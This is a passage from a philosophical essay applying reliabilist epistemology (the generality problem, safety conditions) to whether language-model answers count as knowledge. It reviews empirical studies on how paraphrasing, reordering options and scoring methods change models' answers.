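Juan Comesaña's rule is that the relevant type is believing that p on the basis of evidence E, where p is what the person believes and E is the evidence they used. Wallbridge objects with a variation on the fake barn case. Henry knows he is in fake barn country but does not know that all the fakes are green and all the real barns are red. He sees a red barn and believes that it is a red barn. Beliefs with that content, based on that sort of visual experience, are reliably true, yet Wallbridge thinks Henry's belief is clearly neither justified nor knowledge.

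For the model, p is the proposition that Canberra is the capital, and E is presumably the prompt. Every belief in p is true, so a wild guess passes, as it did under the standard safety formula. We could replace p with "some answer to the question", but then the result depends on how we describe E. The type contains only one prompt if E is the exact text of the prompt, but it contains every wording and every order of the options if E is any text that asks the question.

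Wallbridge's own solution is to divide up the evidence. For example, you see £200 on the kitchen table, then Tina's friend Sam arrives with an oddly shaped box, then you hear an electric guitar from Tina's room. You conclude that she has bought a guitar from Sam for £200. The money is evidence for the price, and Sam's arrival is evidence that he was the seller. Wallbridge requires each of these ways of responding to a reason to be reliable. Henry fails this requirement because he relied partly on the object's barn-like look, which would have misled him about a green fake.

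On this view, a model that chose Canberra partly because it came second did not form its answer reliably, because preferring the second option is generally a bad way to answer questions. That verdict is attractive, but to reach it a researcher has to find out what the model was responding to. A preference for a position also may not count as a reason, and if it doesn't, Wallbridge's condition doesn't apply to it.

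### Splitting until nothing is left

James Beebe uses a statistical rule to pick the relevant type for a belief. He begins with processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in systems with the same basic cognitive abilities. He then divides this group by any factor that changes the probability of a true belief. For example, visual judgements made in good light form a separate group because they are more likely to be true, but judgements made on a Wednesday don't, because the day makes no difference. A group is homogeneous when no further division would change the probability of a true belief, and the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous group that contains the belief.

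Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that if the rule selects any type, a belief counts as reliably formed exactly when it is true. The rule therefore fails, even though it looks principled and easy to apply to test results. Let T be the type the rule selects for some true belief, and let T⁺ be the group of members of T that produced true beliefs.

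1. By definition, P(true | T⁺) = 1.
2. T is homogeneous, so no group within T has a different success rate from T as a whole.
3. Therefore P(true | T) = 1.

If we start from a false belief and group all the members of T that produced false beliefs, the same argument gives P(true | T) = 0. With such groupings, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process, including a true belief held out of wishful thinking.

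The same problem arises with prompts. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. The right option is second in 250 of the questions, and the model gets 240 of those right, or 96%. It gets 560 of the other 750 right, or about 75%. Since position makes a difference, we split the prompts by it. If all ten failures in the smaller group contain a spelling mistake, we can split again. We can continue with length, topic and punctuation until the model gets either every prompt in a group right or every prompt wrong. Every correct answer, including "Canberra", then belongs to a group with a perfect record.

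Dutant and Olsson try several repairs. One is to split a group only when the split moves its success rate across the threshold for reliability. This fails because T⁺ is always above the threshold and the group of false beliefs is always below it. Another is to ignore small differences in success rate. But any mixed group's success rate differs by at least 50 percentage points from that of T⁺ or that of the group of false beliefs, so we would have to ignore differences that large to prevent the collapse.

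A more promising repair comes from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, who allowed only groups that we can pick out without referring to the outcome. If someone draws coloured balls from an urn, his rule allows the group "every third draw" but not "every draw of a red ball". This rules out T⁺. Dutant and Olsson reply with a different Smith, who calls any tree with fairly large leaves a maple. He is often right near maples, and "near maples" doesn't obviously refer to the truth of his belief, so his careless method may still count as reliable there.

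Salmon's restriction is even weaker for prompts. When sampling is off, the text of a prompt determines whether the model answers it correctly. Someone could list the prompts that the model answers correctly, and anyone could then check whether a prompt was on the list without knowing the answer to its question. The listed prompts would form a group with a perfect record, even though the group's definition does not refer to truth.

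There may also be no single broadest group. Suppose a model fails only when the right option isn't second and the question also lacks a question mark. The prompts with the right option second form a perfect group, and so do the prompts with question marks. Neither group contains the other, so the rule gives two types for a prompt with both features, unless we allow groups defined with an "or".

In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa accepts the proof but rejects the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. He adds that a smaller group is admissible only if it differs from the larger one in the problem solved, the procedure used or the kind of system that carries it out. If a process has produced three true beliefs and two false ones by the same procedure, for the same problem and in the same kind of system, we may not separate the true beliefs from the false ones, so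 its success rate stays at 60%.

That seems to exclude good light too, since Smith's problem and procedure could be the same at dusk. Kampa replies that inputs partly define the problem a process solves, and good light supplies different inputs. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that, depending on how we read it, Kampa's proposal either makes types far too narrow or leaves it unclear what reliabilism implies. Prompts illustrate the dilemma, since every prompt is a different input. If every difference in input makes a different problem, each prompt has its own type and the collapse returns. If only some differences do, the original question of which ones matter remains.

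### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, defines a type of process by how it works, without reference to its success rate. An algorithm, in his sense, is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Someone can multiply two numbers by consulting a large table, by repeated addition or by the method most of us learned at school. These are three different algorithms, even when they give the same results. A parameter is a general psychological variable, such as attention or mood, that affects processing in a lawlike way across a wide range of inputs. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if and only if they share the complete algorithm and all the parameter values.

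Lyons avoids the collapse by denying that a difference in content alone makes a different process. Recognising a dog and recognising a cat involve the same algorithm if destroying the mechanism for one would necessarily destroy the mechanism for the other. Being true is not a parameter either, because although it is statistically relevant to success, it doesn't influence how anyone gets from input to output.

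A language model runs the same sequence of calculations on every prompt, so at that level of description all its answers come from one algorithm. A finer description might distinguish recalling a stored fact from copying a word out of the prompt. Researchers could apply Lyons's test by disabling parts of the network, which is far easier than disabling parts of a brain, and checking whether one ability survives without the other.

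His rule also explains what is wrong with "answering four-option questions with the right option second". The model processes the options and their positions, but it isn't told which option is right, so whether the second option is right is not a variable that affects processing. A mistake on a reordered version of the Australian question therefore counts against the original answer.

The rule is less helpful with other changes. Prompt length may well affect processing systematically, whatever the subject. If it does, the model uses different processes to answer a bare question and the same question after a long pasted document, and an error on the long prompt doesn't count against its answer to the bare one. This is defensible, since we don't hold someone's mistakes in the dark against what they see at noon. But it also excuses any weakness that is systematic enough, which was a problem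 with Broncano-Berrocal's rule for telling methods apart too. Lyons says that applying his theory even to people will take a great deal of psychology that nobody has yet worked out. The corresponding laws for models are at least as uncertain.

### How people would describe it

Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson use ordinary speakers' classifications to identify the relevant type. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on categories. People shown a picture of a kitchen chair tend to call it a "chair", because "furniture" conveys almost nothing about the object and "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". Olsson expects people to classify belief formation in a similar way. If Wilma is looking at a tree in broad daylight, most people will say that she sees a tree, and they regard seeing as reliable. Jönsson tested how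 people classify belief formation and found that they tend to choose the same simple verbs, such as "seeing" and "hearing".

Goldman raised an objection in correspondence with Olsson. Suppose John sees Susan while something blocks part of his view. Seeing is reliable, but seeing with a partly blocked view is not. If the obstacle hides her body but not her face, the process seems reliable again. Each added detail can reverse the verdict, and people might not all stop adding details at the same point. Lyons makes the more basic objection that a theory of how people judge whether a belief is justified need not be a theory of whether it is justified.

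Language models make both objections worse. People have no word for what a model does when it produces "Canberra" that is as settled as "see". Some would say that it remembered, others that it looked the answer up or guessed. The choice of word also prejudges whether the model knew the answer, since "guessed" implies that it didn't and "remembered" almost implies that it did. Even if everyone agreed on "answered a question", that description would cover both tasks that the same model does very well and tasks that it does very badly.

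### Buijsman on the range of evaluation

All these rules choose a type of process. Conee and Feldman mention a further task: specifying the situations in which the process has to succeed. For the sake of argument, they adopt William Alston's suggestion of a wide range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter". With an AI system, most of the difficulty may lie in specifying this range. Grote, Genin and Sullivan discuss the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's argument for this view in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, alongside attempts to apply safety conditions to machine learning.

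Buijsman considers a user who sees only a system's output and believes it. The user thinks the same way whatever the input, and the system runs the same algorithm each time. The rules of Comesaña, Lyons, and Olsson and Jönsson therefore all put these beliefs under a single type, believing what this system outputs. Beebe's rule would divide that type further, but Buijsman rejects the rule because of the collapse.

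Nearly every such system is unreliable when judged over all possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless static, and image classifiers rarely have the option of answering "nonsense". Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough, for example. A system can also go out of date, as programs that predicted demand for products did when the pandemic changed what people bought. Yet Buijsman thinks that users can clearly get justified beliefs from some of these systems. If so, justification must depend on reliability over a smaller range of inputs.

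He considers limiting the range to normal circumstances, which Peter Graham, another reliabilist, understands as the circumstances in which a process acquired its function. For an AI system, these might be the circumstances that the training data cover, but training data often omit normal cases, such as a stop sign with tape on it. They might instead be the circumstances that the designers intended, but designers can be too ambitious. They can also be surprised by how much a system can do, as OpenAI probably was by the range of tasks GPT-3 could do. It would be odd if users couldn't rely on GPT-3 for those tasks just because nobody had planned them.

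That leaves the everyday notion of what is normal or typical, which Buijsman examines using programs that classify gender from photographs of faces. One was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group on which it did worst. All these faces are normal, and developers intended such programs for everyone. If we average over normal faces, or over the faces that the program typically receives, its poor results for other people lower the score for white men too. Buijsman finds it plausible that a user is justified in believing the output when the face is a white man's, because the program was trained mainly on such faces and its accuracy on them is therefore no accident. A reliabilist can accept this even if the user sees only the output and doesn't know what sort of face produced it, since on that view justification depends on the process and not on what the user knows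 about it.

Buijsman restricts the range of cases in two ways. He first restricts it by content, keeping only cases where the system gives a similar output or should have given one. If a classifier reports a hammer, we look at its other reports of hammers and at the hammers it missed. Some classifiers identify hammers and teapots well but screens poorly, so an overall score would be misleading.

He then keeps only inputs similar to the actual one, allowing plausible changes and leaving out such things as a third eye on a face. One measure of similarity that he mentions adds up the differences between two inputs x and x′ on each variable k:

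> d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ

Here sₖ is the typical spread of variable k, so that a difference of £1,000 in income doesn't outweigh a difference of ten years in age. The range should be reasonably large, and we must choose it without looking at where the system succeeds. Otherwise someone who multiplies by adding could claim to be reliable about 2 × 2. Success within the range must also not be accidental, a condition Buijsman leaves for future work.

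The size of the range is a matter of balance. If a district of fake barns is large and varied enough to fill the whole range, even an experienced judge of barns is not justified in their judgments there. Buijsman accepts this, but he wants the range to be wide enough that a small cluster of fakes makes no difference.

### From the user to the model

Buijsman asks whether a user's belief is justified, not whether a model knows anything. He calculates a success rate and accepts some errors, whereas strict safety allows none, and he suspects that justification needs a wider range than safety does. His central point still applies here. Even if we describe the method as this model with these settings, we still have to decide which other prompts matter.

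Buijsman's restriction by content improves on the definition of safety for prompts. That definition counts a model as safe on Australia if it answers "Canberra" to every question about a capital. Buijsman would also consider the model's false answer of "Canberra" for New Zealand, along with every other case where it says "Canberra", and would find the model unreliable.

His restriction by input is harder to apply to prompts. A loan application has variables such as age and income, whose differences we can measure, but a prompt has no obvious list of variables. Counting changed characters would treat "Iraq" and "Iran" as nearly the same. The argument that there is only one type is also weaker for the model than for the user. The user thinks in the same way whatever the input was, but the model may process two prompts by different internal mechanisms.

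A more encouraging difference is that researchers can list prompts and run them. Nobody can put Smith back at her window under a thousand other conditions with everything else unchanged, but a researcher can give the same model the Australian question in all 24 orders of its four options. Suppose the model is right in all six orders that have Canberra second and in 14 of the other 18. Its success rate is then 100% on the six and about 83% on the 24. The answer "Canberra" is safe if the neighbourhood contains only those six orders and unsafe, on the strict version, if it contains all 24.

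Running the prompts can show whether the choice of neighbourhood matters, though not which neighbourhood is correct. Dutant and Olsson observe that a reliabilist doesn't need a single relevant type if all the candidate types are reliable or all are unreliable. The equivalent check is easier for strict safety than for a success rate, because adding prompts to a neighbourhood can make a safe answer unsafe but never the reverse, whereas a success rate can go up or down. An answer that is safe on the widest neighbourhood anyone would defend is therefore safe on every smaller one that contains the original prompt. If every neighbourhood anyone would defend contains a wrong answer, the original answer is unsafe on all of them. The generality problem affects only answers that are safe on some of these neighbourhoods and unsafe on others.

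Researchers can easily list every order of four options, but they can't list every rewording of a question, so they have to test a sample. Grote and colleagues explain that a success rate on randomly drawn cases is a good guide to further cases from the same distribution, but that this is no longer guaranteed when the distribution changes. Rewordings written by a paraphrasing program may therefore give a different success rate from rewordings taken from users' messages, even for the same model and question. Researchers who choose between these sources are again deciding which prompts to group together.

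## Experiments with paraphrased questions

A wrong answer to a reworded prompt counts against the original answer only if the rewording asks the same question. Researchers who test models on paraphrases therefore need a test for sameness of meaning. They mostly use one of four: the same truth conditions, mutual entailment, human judgement, or high similarity between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Each test accepts some rewordings that the others reject, so the choice of test affects which prompts count as nearby.

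### Four tests for the same meaning

Two statements have the same truth conditions if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to its rewordings. Questions are neither true nor false, but we can extend the standard to them by requiring that two questions have the same correct answers in every possible situation. This is stricter than requiring the same answer in fact. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Where does Australia's parliament meet?" both have the answer "Canberra", but they don't meet the standard because a parliament can meet outside the capital, as the Dutch one does.

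Sameness of truth conditions is too loose a standard for paraphrase in mathematics. "What is 12 × 13?" and "What is 2 × 78?" have the same answer in every possible situation, yet someone could easily get one right and the other wrong. If sameness of truth conditions were enough, a mistake about the second would make a correct answer to the first unsafe.

Two texts entail each other if each follows from the other. In logic, such texts have the same truth conditions, but in practice researchers often use a classifier trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but strictly the reverse doesn't hold. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, still treats the two as roughly equivalent in many settings, because the context makes clear which animal the speaker means.

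People also rely on context when they judge whether two texts mean the same thing. In another of Wahle's examples, "We met at the club" is a paraphrase of "We met at the nightclub" only if the club isn't, say, a sports club. People can overlook small differences, too. Wahle says that "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean exactly the same thing, but only the second implies that the listener is already putting things off.

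Embeddings can miss much larger differences. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. A doctor would act on these two statements very differently.

Even a rewording that passes all four tests may imply something the original didn't. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) compares "Is the response understandable?" with a version that asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". The paper treats the content as the same but suggests that the longer wording implies a higher standard. The two versions arguably ask different questions, since a difficult text can be understandable without being easy.

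### Synonyms and sentence structure

Researchers have known for years that rewording can change a model's answers. Alkaeed and colleagues describe an earlier study, ParaRel, in which Elazar and colleagues used 328 hand-checked paraphrases covering 38 kinds of fact. Models of the time often filled in the same blank differently when the sentence around it changed.

Kostić and colleagues tested changes in vocabulary and grammar separately. They had the language model Llama 3.3 70B write two versions of three benchmarks, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, but kept the words as far as possible. They then tested 23 models with the randomness switched off. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, and structural changes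 lowered it by 1.64.

An average drop is not a measure of safety, but it does set a minimum. Let A be a model's accuracy on the original questions and A′ its accuracy on the reworded ones. Some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so:

> A − A′ = (share that went from right to wrong) − (share that went from wrong to right)

If accuracy falls from A on the original questions to A′ on the paraphrases, at least A − A′ of all the questions went from right to wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 80.0% on the original questions and 9.3 points less when words were replaced with synonyms, so at least 11.6% of its correct answers became wrong. When the questions' structure was changed instead, the minimum was about 2%. If the neighbourhood contains both the original prompt and its synonym version, the original correct answers that became wrong with synonyms are unsafe, provided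 that the synonyms preserved the questions' meaning and the wrong replies were real false answers.

The first condition is doubtful. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student could probably still guess the answer, but they would have to recognise the theory's name from synonyms, whereas the original tests whether they know the name itself. Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but they report no human check of whether it did.

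Two of their results suggest that such damage may be common. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage, the rewriting model had to leave the answer unchanged, and synonyms did less harm, lowering the average score by 3.38 points. SQuAD is also a different kind of task, which may explain some of the gap. On MMLU, every model that had scored above 50% lost between about 10% and 15% of its original score. Larger models lost more points, which Kostić and colleagues take to mean that they were less robust, but we would expect much the same pattern if the synonyms had spoiled a similar share of the questions for every model, because models that had known more of the answers would lose more points.

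### Rewording the instructions

Many experiments reword the instructions but not the material they apply to. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) applied 26 types of paraphrase to the instructions for 120 tasks, such as labelling the emotion in a Twitter post, and tested five models that are now old. They generated the paraphrases with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained for the purpose. Rewording helped slightly more than it hurt, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%, but the effects differed greatly between models. Changes to word forms, including swaps of modal verbs such as "should" and "must", raised Command R+'s score on summarising by 23.6% and lowered Llama 3 8B's by 16.4%.

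Wahle and colleagues wanted to find better prompts, so an improvement is a good result for them. But if a model answers correctly only after someone has improved the instruction, that correct answer is unsafe whenever the original instruction is nearby.

Some of the improvements also come from added information. In one example, "Determine how people feel about this text" becomes an instruction to determine whether the sentiment is "positive, negative, or neutral". The second version lists the permitted answers. "Disappointed" would be a good answer to the first version, but it isn't one of the three labels.

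Subasic and colleagues studied models that grade other models' output. They took existing grading instructions, had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each, and gave all five versions to five models. To check that the rewordings were equivalent, they measured the similarity of the embeddings, which averaged 0.93 (identical texts score 1). Three people also rated how far each pair of instructions called for the same task, averaging 76 out of 100.

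A similarity of 0.93 suggests near-identity, but a rating of 76 means that people saw some difference in at least some pairs. That average rating could reflect slight doubts about every pair or serious doubts about a few.

The graders' verdicts changed a lot across the rewordings. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 when they ran the same instruction five times. They report 0.24 across the rewordings, although the averages in their breakdown by task come to 0.40. Ten human annotators who worked from the same rewordings reached 0.80, so even by the higher figure the models were far less consistent than people.

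Only some of these results bear on knowledge. Some of the instructions ask whether a reply in a conversation is interesting, and two verdicts on that can differ without either being false. Others ask for a score from 1 to 5, and kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. The best evidence comes from tasks with a fairly definite answer. Average agreement was 0.69 when the models judged whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, and 0.47 when they judged whether it was correct. On the second task, agreement ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120b, so the same rewordings might make many of one model's verdicts unsafe and few of another's.

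Subasic and colleagues also checked whether instructions with more similar embeddings produced more consistent verdicts. They found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.11). This is weak evidence against embeddings as a measure of closeness, because nearly all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95, and a wider range might have shown a relationship. But the result means we can't use small differences in embedding similarity to decide which of two good paraphrases is closer.

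### Clinical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues checked their rewordings more carefully than any of these studies. They started with 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reframing the question. They wrote p for the original and p′ for the new version, and kept p′ only if at least two of three classifiers gave high enough probabilities of entailment in both directions:

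> P(p entails p′) ≥ 0.85 and P(p′ entails p) ≥ 0.85

Each classifier also had to give a low probability of contradiction. Of the 2,000 versions, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these, and 1,761 remained.

Mutual entailment suits the patient description better than the question that follows it, because a question like "What is the most likely diagnosis?" is not a statement and so strictly entails nothing. The clinician's review therefore matters most for changes to the question. Reframing the question and replacing clinical language with everyday language were among the changes that most often altered the models' answers. Changing abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice usually had less effect.

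The 16 models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). Depending on the model and the benchmark, they answered between 15% and 37% of the questions correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest figure, but it answered only 29% of the original questions on that benchmark correctly. A model that is wrong on every version of a question counts as stable here, so a low figure doesn't mean its correct answers are safe.

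A medical version of Qwen3-8B had the highest figure. It answered 72 of the 100 original questions correctly and gave mixed results on 37. Since it got only 28 of the original questions wrong, at least 9 of those 37 are questions it got right. Between 9 and 37 of its 72 correct answers (13% to 51%) were therefore unsafe on the strict version of the definition. We can't narrow this range from Alkaeed and colleagues' summary figures, because their measure counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong.

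Their results also depend on the precision at which they stored the models' parameters, which they reduced to save memory. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B at full precision, its share of mixed results on one benchmark fell from 20% to 12%. Someone who counts both versions as the same model would therefore need to say whether the two versions also use the same method.

A second clinical study is much weaker. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested five older models on 100 questions for each type of change and found that the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. The procedure chose synonyms by embedding similarity, and one of its examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's internal sounds) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it). Alkaeed acknowledges that embedding similarity can miss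 negation and disease stage. The study had no better check, so some of the decline may come from questions whose meaning had changed.

### Mis-scored answers

A scoring program may also mark a model's correct answer wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors explain much of the reported prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's answers change when the prompt varies but the correct answer doesn't. A mis-scored answer is not a false belief, so it has no bearing on safety.

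Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. A template is the text around a question, such as an instruction to choose the best option and a format for the reply. The questions stayed the same. The researchers first scored the answers by common automatic methods. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, rather than reading a full reply. For other questions, a program looked for the expected words or format. They then scored the replies again by asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each matched the correct answer.

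On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under automatic scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their average, was 28 percentage points. When Gemini did the scoring, the standard deviation was half a point. On mathematics problems, where the automatic program could recognise different ways of writing the same answer, its results were about as stable as Gemini's.

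Steady accuracy across templates doesn't show that individual answers are safe. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on each of two templates, but gets a different ten wrong each time. Its accuracy is the same on both, yet ten of the 90 questions it answered correctly on the first template are answered incorrectly on the second.

Hua and colleagues' data contain many such cases. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked on all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. For the other 80 of the 300 questions (27%), the model was right on some templates and wrong on others. These mixed results occurred on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions, where Gemma 2's overall accuracy had barely changed, and on 48% of the questions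 from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. If all 12 templates are nearby and the wrong replies were false answers, the model's correct answers to those 80 questions were unsafe.

Some of the variation may have other causes. The students had instructions to mark ambiguous replies as wrong, and they agreed with one another less often on questions about stories than on most others. The templates for the mathematics problems differed in their worked examples as well as their wording. Still, none of this easily explains the result on GPQA, where the options were explicit and the students agreed closely.

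Later studies support part of the argument. Kostić and colleagues scored the same SQuAD answers by exact match and by similarity of meaning. Averaged over their 23 models, synonyms lowered the exact-match score by 4.2 points and the similarity score by only 1.8, though some of that difference may come from partial credit for wrong answers. Their smallest model scored 13.3% on MMLU, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so many of its replies probably didn't name an option in the expected form.

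The clinical results are harder to interpret. Alkaeed and colleagues counted the letter from A to E to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, much like one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. The model might have answered differently if it had been allowed to write a full reply. But Alkaeed and colleagues used the same template and options for every version of a question, so a clash between the template and the scoring method can't by itself explain why the answer changed.

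Using a model to score the answers also carries a risk, since Subasic and colleagues found that such scores depend on the wording of the grading instruction. Hua and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing Gemini's scoring with the students'. The two agreed closely overall, but less so on the questions about stories. Hua and colleagues' evidence suggests that rigid scoring greatly exaggerates how much a model's accuracy varies with the template, but that many individual answers still vary after better scoring.

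### Questions with a missing subject

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed information that a question needs. One of their 142 questions asks which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. They shortened it to "Of which tribe was this chief?" and kept the same correct answer.

Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened prompts. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It got only the full version right in 97 of these cases and only the shortened version right in 20.

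Those 97 cases don't show that the original answers were unsafe. Without a name or an earlier message, "this chief" refers to nobody, so the shortened prompt isn't about Geronimo. The answer "Cherokee" relies on an unwarranted guess about what the user meant, which is a fault, but it isn't a false claim about Geronimo. Sadi and colleagues note that some of their shortened questions still narrow the answer down considerably, so a few may be nearly equivalent to the originals. We would have to check each pair to decide.

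Their study also shows that people can easily mistake a refusal for a false answer. Two of its authors scored the replies and usually agreed, but both marked many requests for clarification as incorrect. A later check reclassified 247 replies as declining to answer. Anyone who used the original labels to test for safety would count many of those refusals as false beliefs.

### Whether close prompts must mean the same

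Two prompts needn't have the same meaning to be close, but the user must be asking the same question with each in the context where they send it. If a user has just been asking about Geronimo, they can ask "Of which tribe was this chief?" instead of naming him, although the two wordings differ in meaning out of context. A user can also add information without changing the question, as in "I'm moving to Australia next year. What is the capital?" A check that compares only the two texts can therefore exclude prompts that belong in the neighbourhood and admit some that don't.

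One could measure how close two prompts are by the distance between the model's internal representations of them. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026), the distance between representations of prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero to about 70 units as a small Llama model processed them. Part of this increase may reflect larger numbers in the later stages, since Liu and Chu didn't scale these representations to a common length, though they did for an image classifier. In another of their tests, typing errors moved a prompt further than paraphrases did, even though a reader would hardly notice some of the errors.

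Internal distance would be a poor measure of closeness for judging safety. Within each family of models, Liu and Chu found that a quantity based partly on this distance was higher for models whose answers varied more with the template. If we called prompts distant because the model represents them differently, we would tend to exclude the wordings that lead it to err. Broncano-Berrocal's rule for telling methods apart had the same fault.

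A prompt that asks the same question isn't necessarily close either. Someone who knows the warning signs of a heart attack may still give a wrong answer about "myocardial infarction" because they have never learnt the term, and we wouldn't usually conclude that they don't know the signs. One could reply that this person hasn't understood the question, but that this wouldn't explain a wrong answer from a model that responds fluently to both versions. Even if we accept this reply, closeness depends on the user, as it did with the Persian translation. A hospital doctor could easily have typed either term, but a patient who has never come across the clinical one probably couldn't have.

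## Experiments with option order, formatting and typing errors

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is less likely to change its meaning than rewording the question. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, usually without changing the question or the possible answers. Suppose a model always picks the second option. If it has to choose the capital of Australia from four cities, it is right in the 6 orders that put Canberra second and wrong in the other 18. If the user's prompt happened to put Canberra second, the model's answer was correct but unsafe, provided that the other orders count as nearby.

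Different orders of the answer options usually count as nearby possible worlds, because somebody had to choose an order and could easily have chosen another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that the position of the correct answer in MMLU is random. Some options, such as dates, have a customary order, and the meaning of a few depends on the order. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found options such as "all of the above" in 78 of 1,140 MMLU questions. At the top of a list, "all of the above" has nothing to refer to, so moving it there changes the question.

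### Taking the options away

A user could also ask for the capital of Australia without listing any cities. A wrong answer to that prompt counts against the answer "Canberra" only if the list is essential to neither the question nor the method.

Hanna and Feng had models answer questions in their own words without seeing the options, then had the same models match those answers to the options. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 81.6% on MMLU this way, compared with 81.8% when it saw the options from the start. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 74.3% to 68.5%. When a program did the matching by comparing wording and embeddings, GPT-4.1 mini's score dropped to 46.7%, probably because the program often failed to identify which option the free answer meant. Hanna and Feng conclude that hiding the options is not a neutral change.

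There is also a philosophical reason to treat removing the answer options as more than a surface variation. "Which of these four cities is the capital?" is a different question from "What is the capital?" The list narrows the possible answers to four, and someone who can't recall the name may still recognise it. We would say that this person knows which of the four is the capital, even if they would have said "Sydney" without the list. An error on the bare question therefore doesn't make an answer chosen from the list unsafe. This argument doesn't apply to errors after the options are reordered, since every order gives the model the same information.

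One of Hanna and Feng's results is harder to interpret. When they kept a model's free answer fixed and changed only the order of the options it had to match, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice on 12.6% of the questions. In many of these cases the free answer may not have fitted any option well. But if a model writes "Canberra" and then selects Sydney, it has asserted two incompatible things, and the working assumption that a model believes whatever it asserts gives us no way to choose which one to test for safety.

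### How often a new order changes the answer

Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka reported gaps in accuracy of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026). In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), they conjectured that the gaps arise because the model is both unsure which of its top choices is right and biased towards some positions.

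Another early study, *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023), came very close to testing safety. For school science questions that a model had answered correctly with the options in their original order, it counted how many of the possible orders the model got right. Llama 2 70B answered many questions correctly in almost every order. Several other models answered a sizeable group of questions correctly in only a small fraction of orders, so their original success on those questions was mostly luck.

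More recent models do better on average. Li and colleagues put the correct answer first in every MMLU question, then second, third and fourth. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from late 2025, answered directly, its accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between its best and worst positions. The gap was 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Telling the models to think step by step reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points and Qwen3-1.7B's to 5.1, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering was almost unaffected by position.

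Hanna and Feng's results show that a model can change many of its answers when the options are reordered, even if its accuracy barely changes. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once in every position. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was about equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across positions. Yet it changed its choice on 22.5% of the MMLU questions, compared with 20.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. On easier school science questions, the three figures were 8.4%, 6.1% and 30.0%.

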